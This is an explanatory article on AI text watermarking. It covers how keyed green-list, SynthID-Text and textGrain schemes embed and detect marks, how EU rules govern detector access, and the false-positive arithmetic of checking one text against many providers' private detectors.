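# AI text provenance when every provider runs its own private detector

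## How a text watermark works, and why only the key holder can read it

A text watermark is a statistical pattern, invisible to readers, in the words that an AI language model produces. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, not in hidden characters or attached data, it stays with a passage that someone copies and pastes. A program called a detector checks a text for one particular watermark, using a key, the secret number that determines the pattern. The watermark is meant to help establish provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and what processed it.

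Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini chatbot since 2024, but the practice is new for most of the industry. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required providers (companies that offer an AI model or a product built on one) to mark the content their systems generate. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains how the company marks text from its Claude models, and an October update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) extends that company's provenance work to text in the EU. Each watermark depends on its provider's own key, so when one provider's detector flags a passage, the others' detectors will not find a watermark in it. This follows from the mathematics of the method as much as from any company's policy.

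### A keyed source of randomness

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 or more. Separate software, called the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about the day's weather that breaks off after "cold and". A model would almost never continue with "sugary". Both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, and a random number determines which one appears, though most readers would not care which.

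A watermark changes where that random number comes from. The sampler feeds the key and the last few tokens into a hash function, a procedure whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input, and uses the output as the random number. Word choice still varies because the preceding words differ, so the sampler may pick "overcast" in one sentence and "grey" in the next. But anyone with the key can later recompute the number at each position and check whether the words fit those numbers better than they would by chance. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players use the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can tell afterwards that they came from pi.

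The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sketched this idea in 2022 while at OpenAI, and *Claude now watermarks its text*, on the Oxford research group blog Blopig, describes the method. For each candidate token, the sampler derives a number u between 0 and 1 from the key and the recent tokens. It raises u to the power 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave the token, and emits the token with the highest result. As long as the u's behave like random numbers, each token is still chosen with probability exactly p. But the chosen tokens tend to have high u's, which the key holder can detect.

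### The green list: detection by counting

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that is easiest to explain. Before each token, the sampler hashes the preceding token, together with the key if the scheme is private, and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list takes up a fixed share of the vocabulary, written γ (gamma), often one half. A strict version forbids red tokens altogether, which causes errors when the right token is red. After "Barack", for example, the right token is usually "Obama". The practical version instead adds a bonus to the scores of green tokens before the draw. This makes green tokens more likely to be chosen where several words fit about equally well, but has almost no effect where one word is clearly right.

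Because the lists change at every step, the same word is green in one place and red in another. Even Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), which is hostile to the watermark, concedes that Claude will never have a fixed list of preferred words.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists position by position and counts the green tokens. This does not require the model. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, notes that the key and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) are enough. Somebody who wrote without any knowledge of the lists should land on green about γn times in a text of n tokens, and the count should scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of √(nγ(1−γ)). If G is the number of green tokens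 that the detector finds, the test statistic is

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ))

which is simply the surplus of green tokens, measured in standard deviations.

If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a 200-token text would contain 100 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which an unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. In such a false positive, the detector reports a mark in text that its provider's model never processed.

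A second provider's detector, given the same 200 tokens, uses a different key and so produces different green lists, unrelated to the first provider's preference for its own green tokens. Each token has an even chance of being on the second provider's green list, so the expected count is 100 and z is usually near 0, falling between −1 and 1 in about two cases out of three. Ordinary human text would give the same result. The second detector therefore cannot detect the first watermark, even though it is still present at full strength.

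In Puccetti's worked example, a marked passage about a species of turtle had 72 green tokens out of 100 (z = 4.4), while an unmarked passage from the same prompt had 51 out of 91 (z = 1.15). Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured error rates in the original experiment, generating about 500 passages of 200 tokens with a small open model. With a fairly strong green bonus, the marked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them exceeded the detection threshold. The rest were false negatives, meaning AI-generated text that the detector fails to flag. When the researchers halved the bonus, detection fell to 76.7%. At most one human text per run exceeded the threshold.

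The figure of 3 in 100,000 is accurate only if the green counts behave like independent coin flips, and they don't always. A recurring pair of words gets the same colour every time, so a human text that keeps repeating a green pair can exceed the detection threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. The z formula is also an approximation, and according to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) it produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. A careful provider would also measure the false positive rate on real human writing.

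### SynthID-Text

The green bonus has a cost: it shifts the model's probabilities, and a large bonus makes the text worse. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a scheme from Google DeepMind that avoids this, SynthID-Text. It is the method behind Gemini's watermark, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. To produce one token, the sampler goes through these steps:

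1. It hashes the key together with the last few tokens (four in the paper's experiments) to get a seed.
2. From the seed it computes a row of scores for each candidate token. Each score is 0 or 1, and there is one for every round of the tournament that follows.
3. It draws a field of candidates from the model's own probabilities. Likely tokens can appear many times. With three rounds the field has eight entries.
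4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the one with the higher first-round score goes through, and a coin flip breaks ties. The four survivors meet again on their second-round scores, then the last two on their third. The winner becomes the next token of the text.

If the same four-token sequence has already appeared in the response, the sampler skips these steps and draws the next token normally, because repeating the same bias could make the text loop.

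Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which would require over a billion candidates if the software ran the tournament literally. The software can get the same result by adjusting probabilities round by round, and *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the rule. If r is the combined probability of all tokens that score 1 in a round, the software multiplies the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − r and that of every other token by 1 − r. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50% and only "overcast" scores 1. Then r = 0.5, so "overcast" rises to 75% and "grey" drops to 25%. If a different seed gives only "grey" a 1, the shift is reversed. Averaged over all seeds, both words stay at 50%, and the literature calls a watermark with this property non-distortionary.

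The detector recomputes the scores of every token in the text and averages them over all tokens and rounds. In text unrelated to the key, each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected mean is 0.5. For 200 tokens and 30 rounds, the mean of the 6,000 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.0065, so a mean of 0.53 would be more than four standard deviations above the expected value.

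The mean rises more when the model had more choice between words. If two different words meet in the first round, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only when both words do. If a word meets a copy of itself, the winner has a score of 1 half the time. When two words are equally likely, half the pairs are mixed, so the winning score is 1 in 62.5% of cases. When one word has a 98% probability and the other 2%, few pairs are mixed and the figure is 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

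Each round uses up some of the remaining freedom, so later rounds add less than early ones, and a refined version of the score gives the early rounds more weight. Dathathri and colleagues also trained a statistical model that estimates the probability of a watermark directly, which performs better. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, argues that such an estimate offers no principled way to guarantee, for example, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. This objection seems right when someone's degree or job depends on the result, but it applies only to that way of scoring. The same watermark also supports ordinary hypothesis tests with a stated error rate.

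Google tested whether the watermark makes text worse by routing a random fraction of live Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Across nearly 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. These ratings come only from users who choose to click, and they are a rough measure of writing quality. In a smaller controlled study, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and also found no significant difference in grammar, correctness, helpfulness or two other qualities. The one drawback Dathathri and colleagues report is some loss of variety between responses to the same prompt. The live test measured only quality, not how often a detector finds the watermark.

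### One published method, many private keys

Google DeepMind has published SynthID-Text in full, including the code, but two providers that both use it still cannot read each other's marks. As with the green list, every score depends on a hash of the key, and a hash function of this type gives unrelated outputs for different keys. With the wrong key, the scores are as random as fair coin flips, and a nearly right key does no better than a random one. Anthropic says its own key cannot show whether a different AI wrote a text, even if that AI has a watermark, since the other watermark would have a different key and possibly a different method.

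Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) quotes DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, who expected developers to build the tool into their systems and "introduce their own private key". DeepMind released the tool through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends a key of 20 to 30 random numbers for each model and advises developers to store it securely, because anyone who obtains it may be able to replicate the watermark. Each key also needs its own detector, trained on at least 10,000 examples. Google confirmed in a 2026 reply on its developer forum that the open-source detector works only for models that people host themselves with their own keys, and not on text from Gemini.

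Several models can technically share a watermark. According to Hugging Face, models with the same tokenizer can use one configuration and one detector, as long as the detector's training data includes examples from all of them. Rival providers would have to adopt the same tokenizer and trust each other with a secret that protects both their watermarks.

Outsiders without a key may not even be able to tell whether a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran published tests that need no key on Claude and could not establish whether it had one, although Anthropic says it does.

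### Where the signal runs thin

Text length has the simplest effect on the score. If 65% of a text's tokens are green, as in the 200-token example, and half the vocabulary is green at each step, the formula reduces to z = 0.3√n, so quadrupling the length doubles z. With the same share of green tokens, z is about 2.1 for 50 tokens, which is too weak to justify an accusation, and about 8.5 for 800.

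The other factor is how freely the model can choose each token. Researchers measure this as entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probabilities more widely over possible next tokens. Anthropic's example is a sentence naming Isaac Newton's most famous work, "Principia…", where the next word has to be "Mathematica". A watermark has no choice to influence there, so a dense factual passage carries less of it than an essay of the same length. The failures that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found fit this pattern. A loose, invented continuation of a band's biography scored z = 12.73, but a hockey report from a source full of formatted dates and times scored only 2.40. A football story in which the model reproduced an existing article nearly word for word scored −1.13, below the score expected by chance.

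Code is an extreme case, because changing one term often breaks a program. According to *CATMark* (2025), green-list schemes add few extra green tokens to code because the model is so confident about the next token, so z stays low. Anthropic expects a watermark in code to be mostly in comments and other places where the wording is arbitrary. The settings that control the randomness of the draw also matter. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six of the company's older models may not carry the mark reliably when a developer changes those settings from their defaults. More capable models may also be harder to watermark, since Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token.

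Editing weakens the signal gradually. A replacement word's score is random instead of biased. The word also changes the seed for the next few tokens, so with a four-token window, replacing one token can spoil the evidence from five. After that, the window contains only original text and the pattern resumes. A long watermarked passage therefore usually remains detectable after light corrections, but a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

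### What a detected mark shows

A positive result means that the provider's model probably processed the text at some point, but it does not identify the author.

The strength of a text watermark depends on how many words the model was free to choose. Suppose a historian writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it into English. The research, argument and sentence order are hers, but the model chose every English word, so the translation carries the watermark at full strength. If she instead writes in English and asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the wording is her own, and only a handful of corrections can carry the watermark, probably too few to register. A detector would very likely flag the first version and pass the second, even though the AI authored neither. Many other requests, such as tightening a draft, fall between these cases, and their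 scores may be intermediate and hard to interpret.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) studies a deliberate use of the same effect, in which a model rephrases an existing document so that the new version carries a watermark, no matter who wrote the original.

A watermark score does not show what the user intended or how good the draft was before the model changed it, which matters to anyone who wants to use detection as evidence. Blopig points out that translation is the most legitimate form of help that researchers who are not native English speakers depend on, so a journal that treated every mark as a sign of ghost-writing would harm them first. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act lifts the duty to mark where a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", but a detector cannot identify those cases, and Puccetti observes that the Act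 never defines what counts as assistive.

According to Anthropic, Claude's watermark contains no information about the user or the conversation. Someone may also have cut the text or mixed it with other material after the model produced it. A negative result can mean that a person wrote the text, that it came from another provider's model or an older model without a watermark, or that the passage is too short or too heavily revised to test.

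The AI detection software familiar from schools and universities, such as Pangram, works without a key. It estimates whether an AI wrote a text from stylistic habits that are more common in machine prose than in human prose, such as certain words and sentence patterns. It can be tried on text from any provider, watermarked or not. However, Dathathri and colleagues note that such tools perform poorly on kinds of text unlike their training data, that they may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often, and that the differences they rely on may shrink as models improve. A watermark test does not depend on whether the writing sounds like a machine, and its operator can choose the false-positive rate by setting the threshold, if the statistical assumptions hold. But it can only identify text from the provider whose key it uses.

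## Who can query each provider's detector

Only a provider's own detector can find its watermark, so anyone who wants to check a text depends on that provider for access. As of early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no public page where people can test a paragraph for the company's mark. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) made this point about Claude on November 20. All three companies do let the public check images. Text is treated differently partly because EU rules require providers to mark it but, for now, let them limit who can check for the mark.

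### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* explains that the Act distinguishes providers, which build and distribute AI systems, from deployers, which use them.

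It took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply, so the transition period has only just ended.

Article 50(2) does not specify who must be able to detect the marks. Read literally, it might allow a detector that only regulators can use. The rules on access are in the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the European Commission's AI Office issued. Signing it is voluntary. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations had signed by August 2, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft.

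Signatories of the Code commit to offering detection free of charge. As an exception, Sub-measure 2.1.2 lets them restrict detectors for free-form text to expert users for a limited time. Free-form text means bare characters, such as a pasted paragraph, which cannot carry attached metadata. Anthropic and OpenAI now run their text detectors on this expert-access basis.

As OpenAI describes the Code, signatories also do not have to watermark code snippets or outputs shorter than 200 tokens, about 150 words in English. The limit applies to the length of the model's output, not the length of the passage somebody later checks. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay one short paragraph at a time may therefore get text that signatories do not have to watermark. A 100-word quotation from a long, watermarked answer may be too short to test.

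### Anthropic

Anthropic watermarks text wherever it offers Claude, inside and outside the EU. In August, it said it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It started with models released after August 2 and later added older ones. Its list now has 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark also appears in text that customers get from these models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Because Anthropic applies the watermark at the model level, apps built on Claude also produce marked text, including apps that carry another company's name.

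Anthropic offers its text detector in what it calls a private preview, and organisations apply through an online form. Eligible applicants include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Anthropic also admits some business customers that must check marks on their own Claude output to comply with the Act. It plans to expand access but has set no date.

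Its guidance contains no error rates or minimum length, only a warning that a very short passage may not give a reliable signal. Nemecek and colleagues write that outsiders also cannot find out how strong the watermark is, whether the software switches it off where the next word is highly predictable, or how the company manages its keys and calibrates the detector. They point out that publishing the watermark's settings would reveal nothing about the key. By their account, no provider had disclosed its detector's calibration as of September.

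The closest public substitute for testing Anthropic's detector is a test by Nemecek and colleagues of the open-source version of SynthID-Text, the method on which Claude's watermark is based. They generated answers to 500 questions with each of two models whose parameters anyone can download, and set the detector to a false positive rate of 1%. It detected the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages from both models, and in 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On computer code, it did little better than guessing. Anthropic's detector may well perform better, because they scored the texts with a simple average instead of using the trained detector that comes with the software, but only the company and its approved users can check.

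### OpenAI and textGrain

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, 2026, calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The company uses them more sparingly than Anthropic does. It watermarks ChatGPT text in the EU, and its plan also covers Codex, its coding agent. API customers (developers who build on OpenAI's models) can turn on the watermark anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. ChatGPT text written outside the EU, such as an essay written in London or Chicago, therefore normally has no watermark.

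OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out its mathematics, drawing on the company's technical report. The method addresses a weakness of Aaronson's scheme, in which the key and the preceding words completely determine the next token. With a fixed key, the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. In textGrain the key influences each choice but leaves part of it to chance:

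1. Using the key and the preceding tokens, the software sorts the vocabulary into blocks.
2. It prepares several alternative versions of the model's probabilities, called columns. Every combination of block and column gets a random-looking score that depends on the key.
3. Within each column, it shifts probability towards the blocks with high scores. Averaged over all the columns, each block must keep its original probability, and the key's total influence must stay within a fixed budget.
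4. The key selects one column, and the sampler makes a fresh random draw from it. Tokens in the same block keep their original probabilities relative to one another.

The budget in step 3 has an exact definition. Let π(b, j) be the joint probability of block b and column j, and G(b, j) the score of that combination. The software chooses π to make the sum of π(b, j) × G(b, j) as large as possible, on condition that

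D(π ‖ π₀) ≤ β · H(P)

The term π₀ is the joint distribution block and column would have if they were independent, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the column reveals about the block. H(P) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. The setting β, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of that entropy the key may use.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50% and fall into different blocks. With two columns, one might give "overcast" 75% and "grey" 25%, and the other the reverse, so each word still averages 50%. The original choice has an entropy of one bit, and knowing the column reveals about 0.19 bits of it, so this split requires a β of at least 0.19. If β is 0, both columns stay at 50–50 and there is no watermark. If β is 1, the key may determine the choice completely.

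To test a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the blocks, the scores and the selected column at every position. It looks up the score of the block containing the actual token and converts it to a number Y between 0 and 1. In text unrelated to the key, Y is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while marked text has more high values. The detector adds up −log(1 − Y) over all tokens. Each term averages 1 in unmarked text, so the expected total for 200 tokens is 200. If the tokens behave independently, a threshold of 234 would give a false positive rate of about 1%.

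OpenAI reports its detection rates at that 1% level, and Rijo (2026) relays the main results in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Editing quickly weakens the signal, with detection dropping to 17% after 25% of the words were changed.

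Detection rates also vary by language. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts on diverse topics in English, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages, and measured detection in each. At the standard watermark setting, Spanish had the highest rate, at 69.0%, and Romanian the lowest, at 42.2%. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark for languages below 60%, which raised their rates. Even the Spanish rate was lower than the rate for the psychology passages, so psychology is probably a favourable subject for detection, although the two tests may also have used texts of different lengths.

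OpenAI found that its latest model, Astra, performed about equally well on benchmarks with and without the watermark. In earlier ChatGPT tests, the watermark did not change how often users clicked thumbs-down. OpenAI also reports that textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text in the company's own comparisons. According to Rijo, the documents released with the announcement contain no figures for those comparisons.

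*TextSeal2* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, gives textGrain some support. It tested textGrain on 200-token answers from the open model Qwen3.5-9B, at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. textGrain's detector found 89% of the marked answers in one setting and 67% in another. Among a group of schemes, textGrain detected the most marked text for a given variety of answers. *TextSeal2* objects that textGrain slows generation, partly because it works less well with speculative decoding, where software drafts several tokens ahead for the model to check. OpenAI describes the effect on speed as negligible.

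Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, however, prove that textGrain is harder to detect in edited text than some older schemes. In their setup, a text has n tokens, and a share n⁻ᵖ of them keep the watermark after editing. The language model's uncertainty at each step is proportional to n⁻ᵠ. A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. In the basic version of the result, a long enough textGrain passage is detectable if p + q < 1/2, while the condition for Aaronson's scheme is 2p + q < 1. The conditions are the same when q is 0. When q is 0.3, p must be below 0.2 for textGrain but only below 0.35 for Aaronson's scheme, which therefore tolerates more editing.

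This does not contradict *TextSeal2*, which compared schemes at equal variety. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee study how detection scales as texts grow very long, so their result gives no detection rate for an ordinary essay. They also show that the loss comes from the limited number of columns, not from leaving some of the choice to chance. Detection can improve if the number of columns grows, though OpenAI's way of adding up the scores would then miss some texts that a better test could identify.

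Access to OpenAI's text detector is narrower than access to Anthropic's. OpenAI accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance, the reliability of detection, or how people understand the results. It decides case by case and does not charge for checks. Its first partners include John Thickstun at Cornell University, Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich and researchers at the Kempelen Institute in Slovakia. Developers who turn on the watermark do not get access to the detector, so they cannot test whether the watermark survives in their own products. The detector reports only whether it found a watermark and does not identify the user or the prompt.

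### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on October 7, 2026, but the tool does not accept text. It accepts images, video and audio, according to the agency Opace, which checked Google's pages on October 30. Google began watermarking Gemini text in May 2024 and also uses the name SynthID for that watermark, which causes confusion.

When the SynthID Detector portal was open only to active journalists and verification professionals, Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* already described it as a tool for images, audio and video. Applicants had to use a corporate email address so that Google could confirm where they worked. Google's open-source text detector does not make up for the portal's lack of text detection, since it works only with keys that developers create for their own models.

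Microsoft and Meta have also signed the Code, which commits them to providing detection. Microsoft also distributes other companies' models. Claude text from its Foundry service carries Anthropic's watermark. For OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI says coverage varies by model and type of content, and refers customers to Microsoft. Two businesses that use the same OpenAI model may produce text with different marks, or with none, depending on where they bought access. Article 50(2) also applies to the French provider Mistral when it offers generative systems in the EU.

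| Provider | Text it marks | Method | Who can query the text detector | Published detection figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 Claude models, worldwide, including through cloud partners | A version of SynthID-Text | Eligible organisations, including media, fact-checkers and educational organisations; some business customers | None |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT in the EU; API worldwide if the customer turns it on | textGrain | Approved research, academic and similar institutions | About 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, for psychology text at 1% false positives |
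| Google | Gemini app and website | SynthID-Text | The public SynthID Detector does not accept text | None for the deployed text detector |

### Open checks for files, closed checks for text

Checking a file is much easier than checking text. OpenAI has a public web page where anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF and see whether it carries one of the company's provenance signals. The page opened for images in May 2026 and added audio in July. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, describes an API that lets other software run the same kind of check on images up to 50 megabytes and audio up to a minute long. For text checks, the guide refers readers to an application form.

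Anthropic also has a free public checker, which looks for Content Credentials, the signed metadata that Claude attaches to files it produces. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* states that "the tool does not check text". OpenAI's page can verify a PDF essay exported from ChatGPT because the file has signed metadata. If someone copies the essay into an email, the public cannot check it, although the text may still carry the watermark.

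Rijo quotes OpenAI as saying it keeps the text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The concern is that members of the public would draw the wrong conclusion from a result. Providers also have a separate security argument for limiting access.

Many people would read "no watermark found" as "a person wrote this", which would often be false. At the published rates, a fifth of 200-token psychology passages from ChatGPT would pass as unmarked, and so would most of the Romanian texts at the standard setting. ChatGPT text from outside the EU would almost always pass, because OpenAI does not mark it by default.

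But OpenAI's image checker has a similar weakness, and OpenAI warns users in its developer guide that "not detected" doesn't prove a person made the content. A public text detector could carry the same warning and refuse passages below a minimum length. It could also report uncertainty. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the detector Google released with SynthID-Text can answer "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain".

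Restricting access does not remove the errors either, because an approved organisation gets the same false positives as anyone else would. Researchers who study detection are likely to handle them well, but Anthropic's list also includes law enforcement and educational organisations, which may act on a result against a particular person who cannot run the test. People without access can still use software that guesses from style, which also makes errors. OpenAI's reason is a good one for a cautious trial period but a weak one for keeping the detectors closed permanently, and the Code's exception is temporary.

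California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires large providers to offer the public a free tool for detecting image, video and audio content from their own systems. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start date to August 2, 2026. The requirement does not cover text, so a provider can comply with a media detector and still use the EU Code's exception for text.

### A fact-checker, a teacher and a student

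Suppose a fact-checker in Warsaw receives a 300-word statement and a photograph. She can upload the photograph to OpenAI's and Google's public tools within minutes. To check the statement, her organisation can apply to Anthropic, which lists fact-checkers among its eligible users. OpenAI's terms appear to exclude her from checking text unless her organisation studies detection itself. OpenAI does offer newsrooms and fact-checkers higher usage limits, but only for checking media files. Google's public tool does not accept the statement. At best, she can test the statement only for Claude's watermark, and if it is absent, the text may still come from ChatGPT or Gemini.

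Both Anthropic and OpenAI describe their terms as consistent with the Code, so signatories evidently differ on which experts they must admit.

A teacher is in a weaker position than the fact-checker because providers give access to organisations rather than individuals. Her school could apply to Anthropic as an educational organisation. It could not use OpenAI's detector to check homework for AI text, although a university department that researches detection might qualify. If her school got access, the results would depend on which product each student had used. Claude text carries a watermark everywhere, while ChatGPT text normally carries one only in the EU. If two students in London cheated, one with Claude and the other with ChatGPT, normally only the Claude user would risk detection.

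The teacher would also need to know how often the detector is wrong. Suppose a school collects 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and ChatGPT wrote 50 of them with its watermark switched on. At OpenAI's published rates for psychology text, the detector would flag about 48 of those 50, along with 9 or 10 of the 950 that students wrote. About one flag in six would be false. If ChatGPT had written only 10 of the essays, about half the flags would be false. A provider can choose a stricter threshold than the 1% in these tests, but the detector would then miss more AI text. Anthropic has not published its threshold, so a school cannot do this calculation for Claude.

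The student a school accuses has the least access of the three. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its text detector to private individuals, so he cannot test his essay before he hands it in or repeat the school's test afterwards. He can ask the school which passage it tested and what the result was. He can also argue that the result does not prove what the school believes, for example because Claude only translated an essay he had written himself. But if the detector is wrong, he has no independent way to show it. Nemecek and colleagues observe that the provider calibrates the detector, decides who may query it and settles disputes about its output, so a person can challenge a wrong attribution only through the tools of the company that made the attribution. They call for a way to dispute results that does not depend on the provider alone.

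The Code provides for a digitally signed detection result that the user can download. The fact-checker could use it to show editors and readers that the result came from the provider's detector and that nobody altered it, which a screenshot cannot establish. The student could ask the school for the signed file instead of relying on a teacher's account of it. If the file identifies the exact text, he can check whether the school tested his whole essay, a short extract, or an edited version. The signature cannot show whether the detector was right, and a signed negative result would not prove that he wrote the essay himself.

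## Checking one text against many detectors

A newspaper editor receives an anonymous memo of about 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens, and wants to know whether an AI wrote it. The memo doesn't indicate which provider's detector to use, so she has to try them all. Today she could probably get access only to Anthropic's, but the other signatories of the EU Code have committed to offering detection too. Suppose that ten providers have approved her for access.

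### Ten answers on different scales

The keys stay with the providers, so she has to send them the memo itself. Under the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), she can download a signed result, which must include a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the submitted text, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp. If the providers use the same hash function, identical hashes prove that all ten tested the same text. She should keep a master copy, because one extra space would change the hash.

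Detectors may report their results in different forms. The Code requires each result to indicate, where feasible, whether it rests on metadata, a watermark or another technique, but there is no common scale or maximum error rate. Anthropic says its key can give the likelihood that Claude partly wrote the text. OpenAI's text detector gives only a yes or no, and OpenAI's *Content Provenance Checks* lists the same two outcomes for media files. Google's open-source detector can also return "uncertain".

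The editor cannot easily convert one kind of answer into another. A z-score of 2.33 means that about 1% of unmarked texts would score at least that high, which is different from a 99% chance that an AI wrote the memo. To calculate that probability, a provider has to assume what fraction of the submissions its own model wrote. A provider that assumes half will report a higher probability than one that assumes a tenth, even from equally strong evidence.

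A yes-or-no result doesn't show the detector's threshold. If the memo scores 2.8 on two detectors, the one set to a 1% false positive rate will flag it and the one set to 0.1% will not. Even text length is hard to compare, because tokenizers split words differently. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026), which proposes a common watermark for all providers, gives the example of the word "watermark", which is one token for the open model Qwen2.5, two for Pythia and three for TinyLlama.

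### How false positives add up

Suppose a person wrote the memo without any AI. Each detector has a probability α of flagging it by mistake, and a probability 1 − α of correctly finding nothing. If the k detectors make their errors independently, the probability that all of them find nothing is (1 − α)ᵏ. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If ten detectors each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a human-written memo is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Stopping at the first positive result does not lower this chance, and neither does changing the order in which the detectors are run.

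Independence is usually a fair assumption when the keys differ, because the hash functions give unrelated scores to the same words. In a similar search, Wang and Li tested human texts with six different tokenizers, set each test to a 1% false positive rate, and counted the texts that at least one test flagged. For five watermarking methods, the share was between 5.4% and 5.8%, while the formula gives 5.85%. They changed the tokenizer within each method rather than testing six providers' detectors, but a wrong tokenizer scrambles the scores in much the same way as a wrong key.

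The assumption fails when two detectors run the same test. The Code lets an app maker rely on its model supplier's detector. If the editor asks both companies, she gets the same answer twice and should count it once.

Repetitive texts, such as contracts and official forms, pose a less obvious problem. If a detector counts every repeat, their scores become more extreme under any key. Wang and Li found this with human-written Chinese text, in which the byte sequences their method scores often recur. When their detector counted every repeat, z exceeded 3 in 1.3% of tests, about ten times the theoretical rate. When it counted each sequence once, the rate fell to 0.08%.

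An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some texts. Suppose a tenth of all texts are repetitive and have a 5.5% false positive rate at every detector, while the rest have a rate of 0.5%. Each provider can then truthfully report an average of 1%. With ten detectors, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8.7% overall, slightly below what the formula gives for independent errors, but it is 43% for repetitive texts and 5% for the rest. People who regularly write repetitive texts, such as contracts, would face the higher risk.

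### The price of a stricter threshold

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable total false positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the total at 1% across ten detectors, each detector's rate must be 0.1%. The correction works even if the errors are not independent, because the total cannot exceed the sum of the individual rates. If the scores are normally distributed, each detector's threshold rises from z = 2.33 to z = 3.09.

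A higher threshold misses more marked text unless the text is longer. A marked text's score varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1. For a detector to catch 90% of marked texts, the expected z must therefore be 1.28 above the threshold, which is 3.61 for one detector and 4.37 for ten. Because z grows with the square root of the length, the text must be longer by a factor of

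(4.37 / 3.61)² ≈ 1.47

or about 47%. In the earlier green-list example, 65% of a marked text's tokens are green and z is about 0.3√n, so the required length rises from 145 tokens to 212. If the text cannot be longer, the detection rate falls from 90% to about 70%.

| Detectors | Chance of a false positive at 1% each | Rate per detector for a 1% total | z threshold | Tokens needed for 90% detection |
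|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% | 2.33 | 145 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 2.58 | 165 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 2.88 | 192 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 3.09 | 212 |
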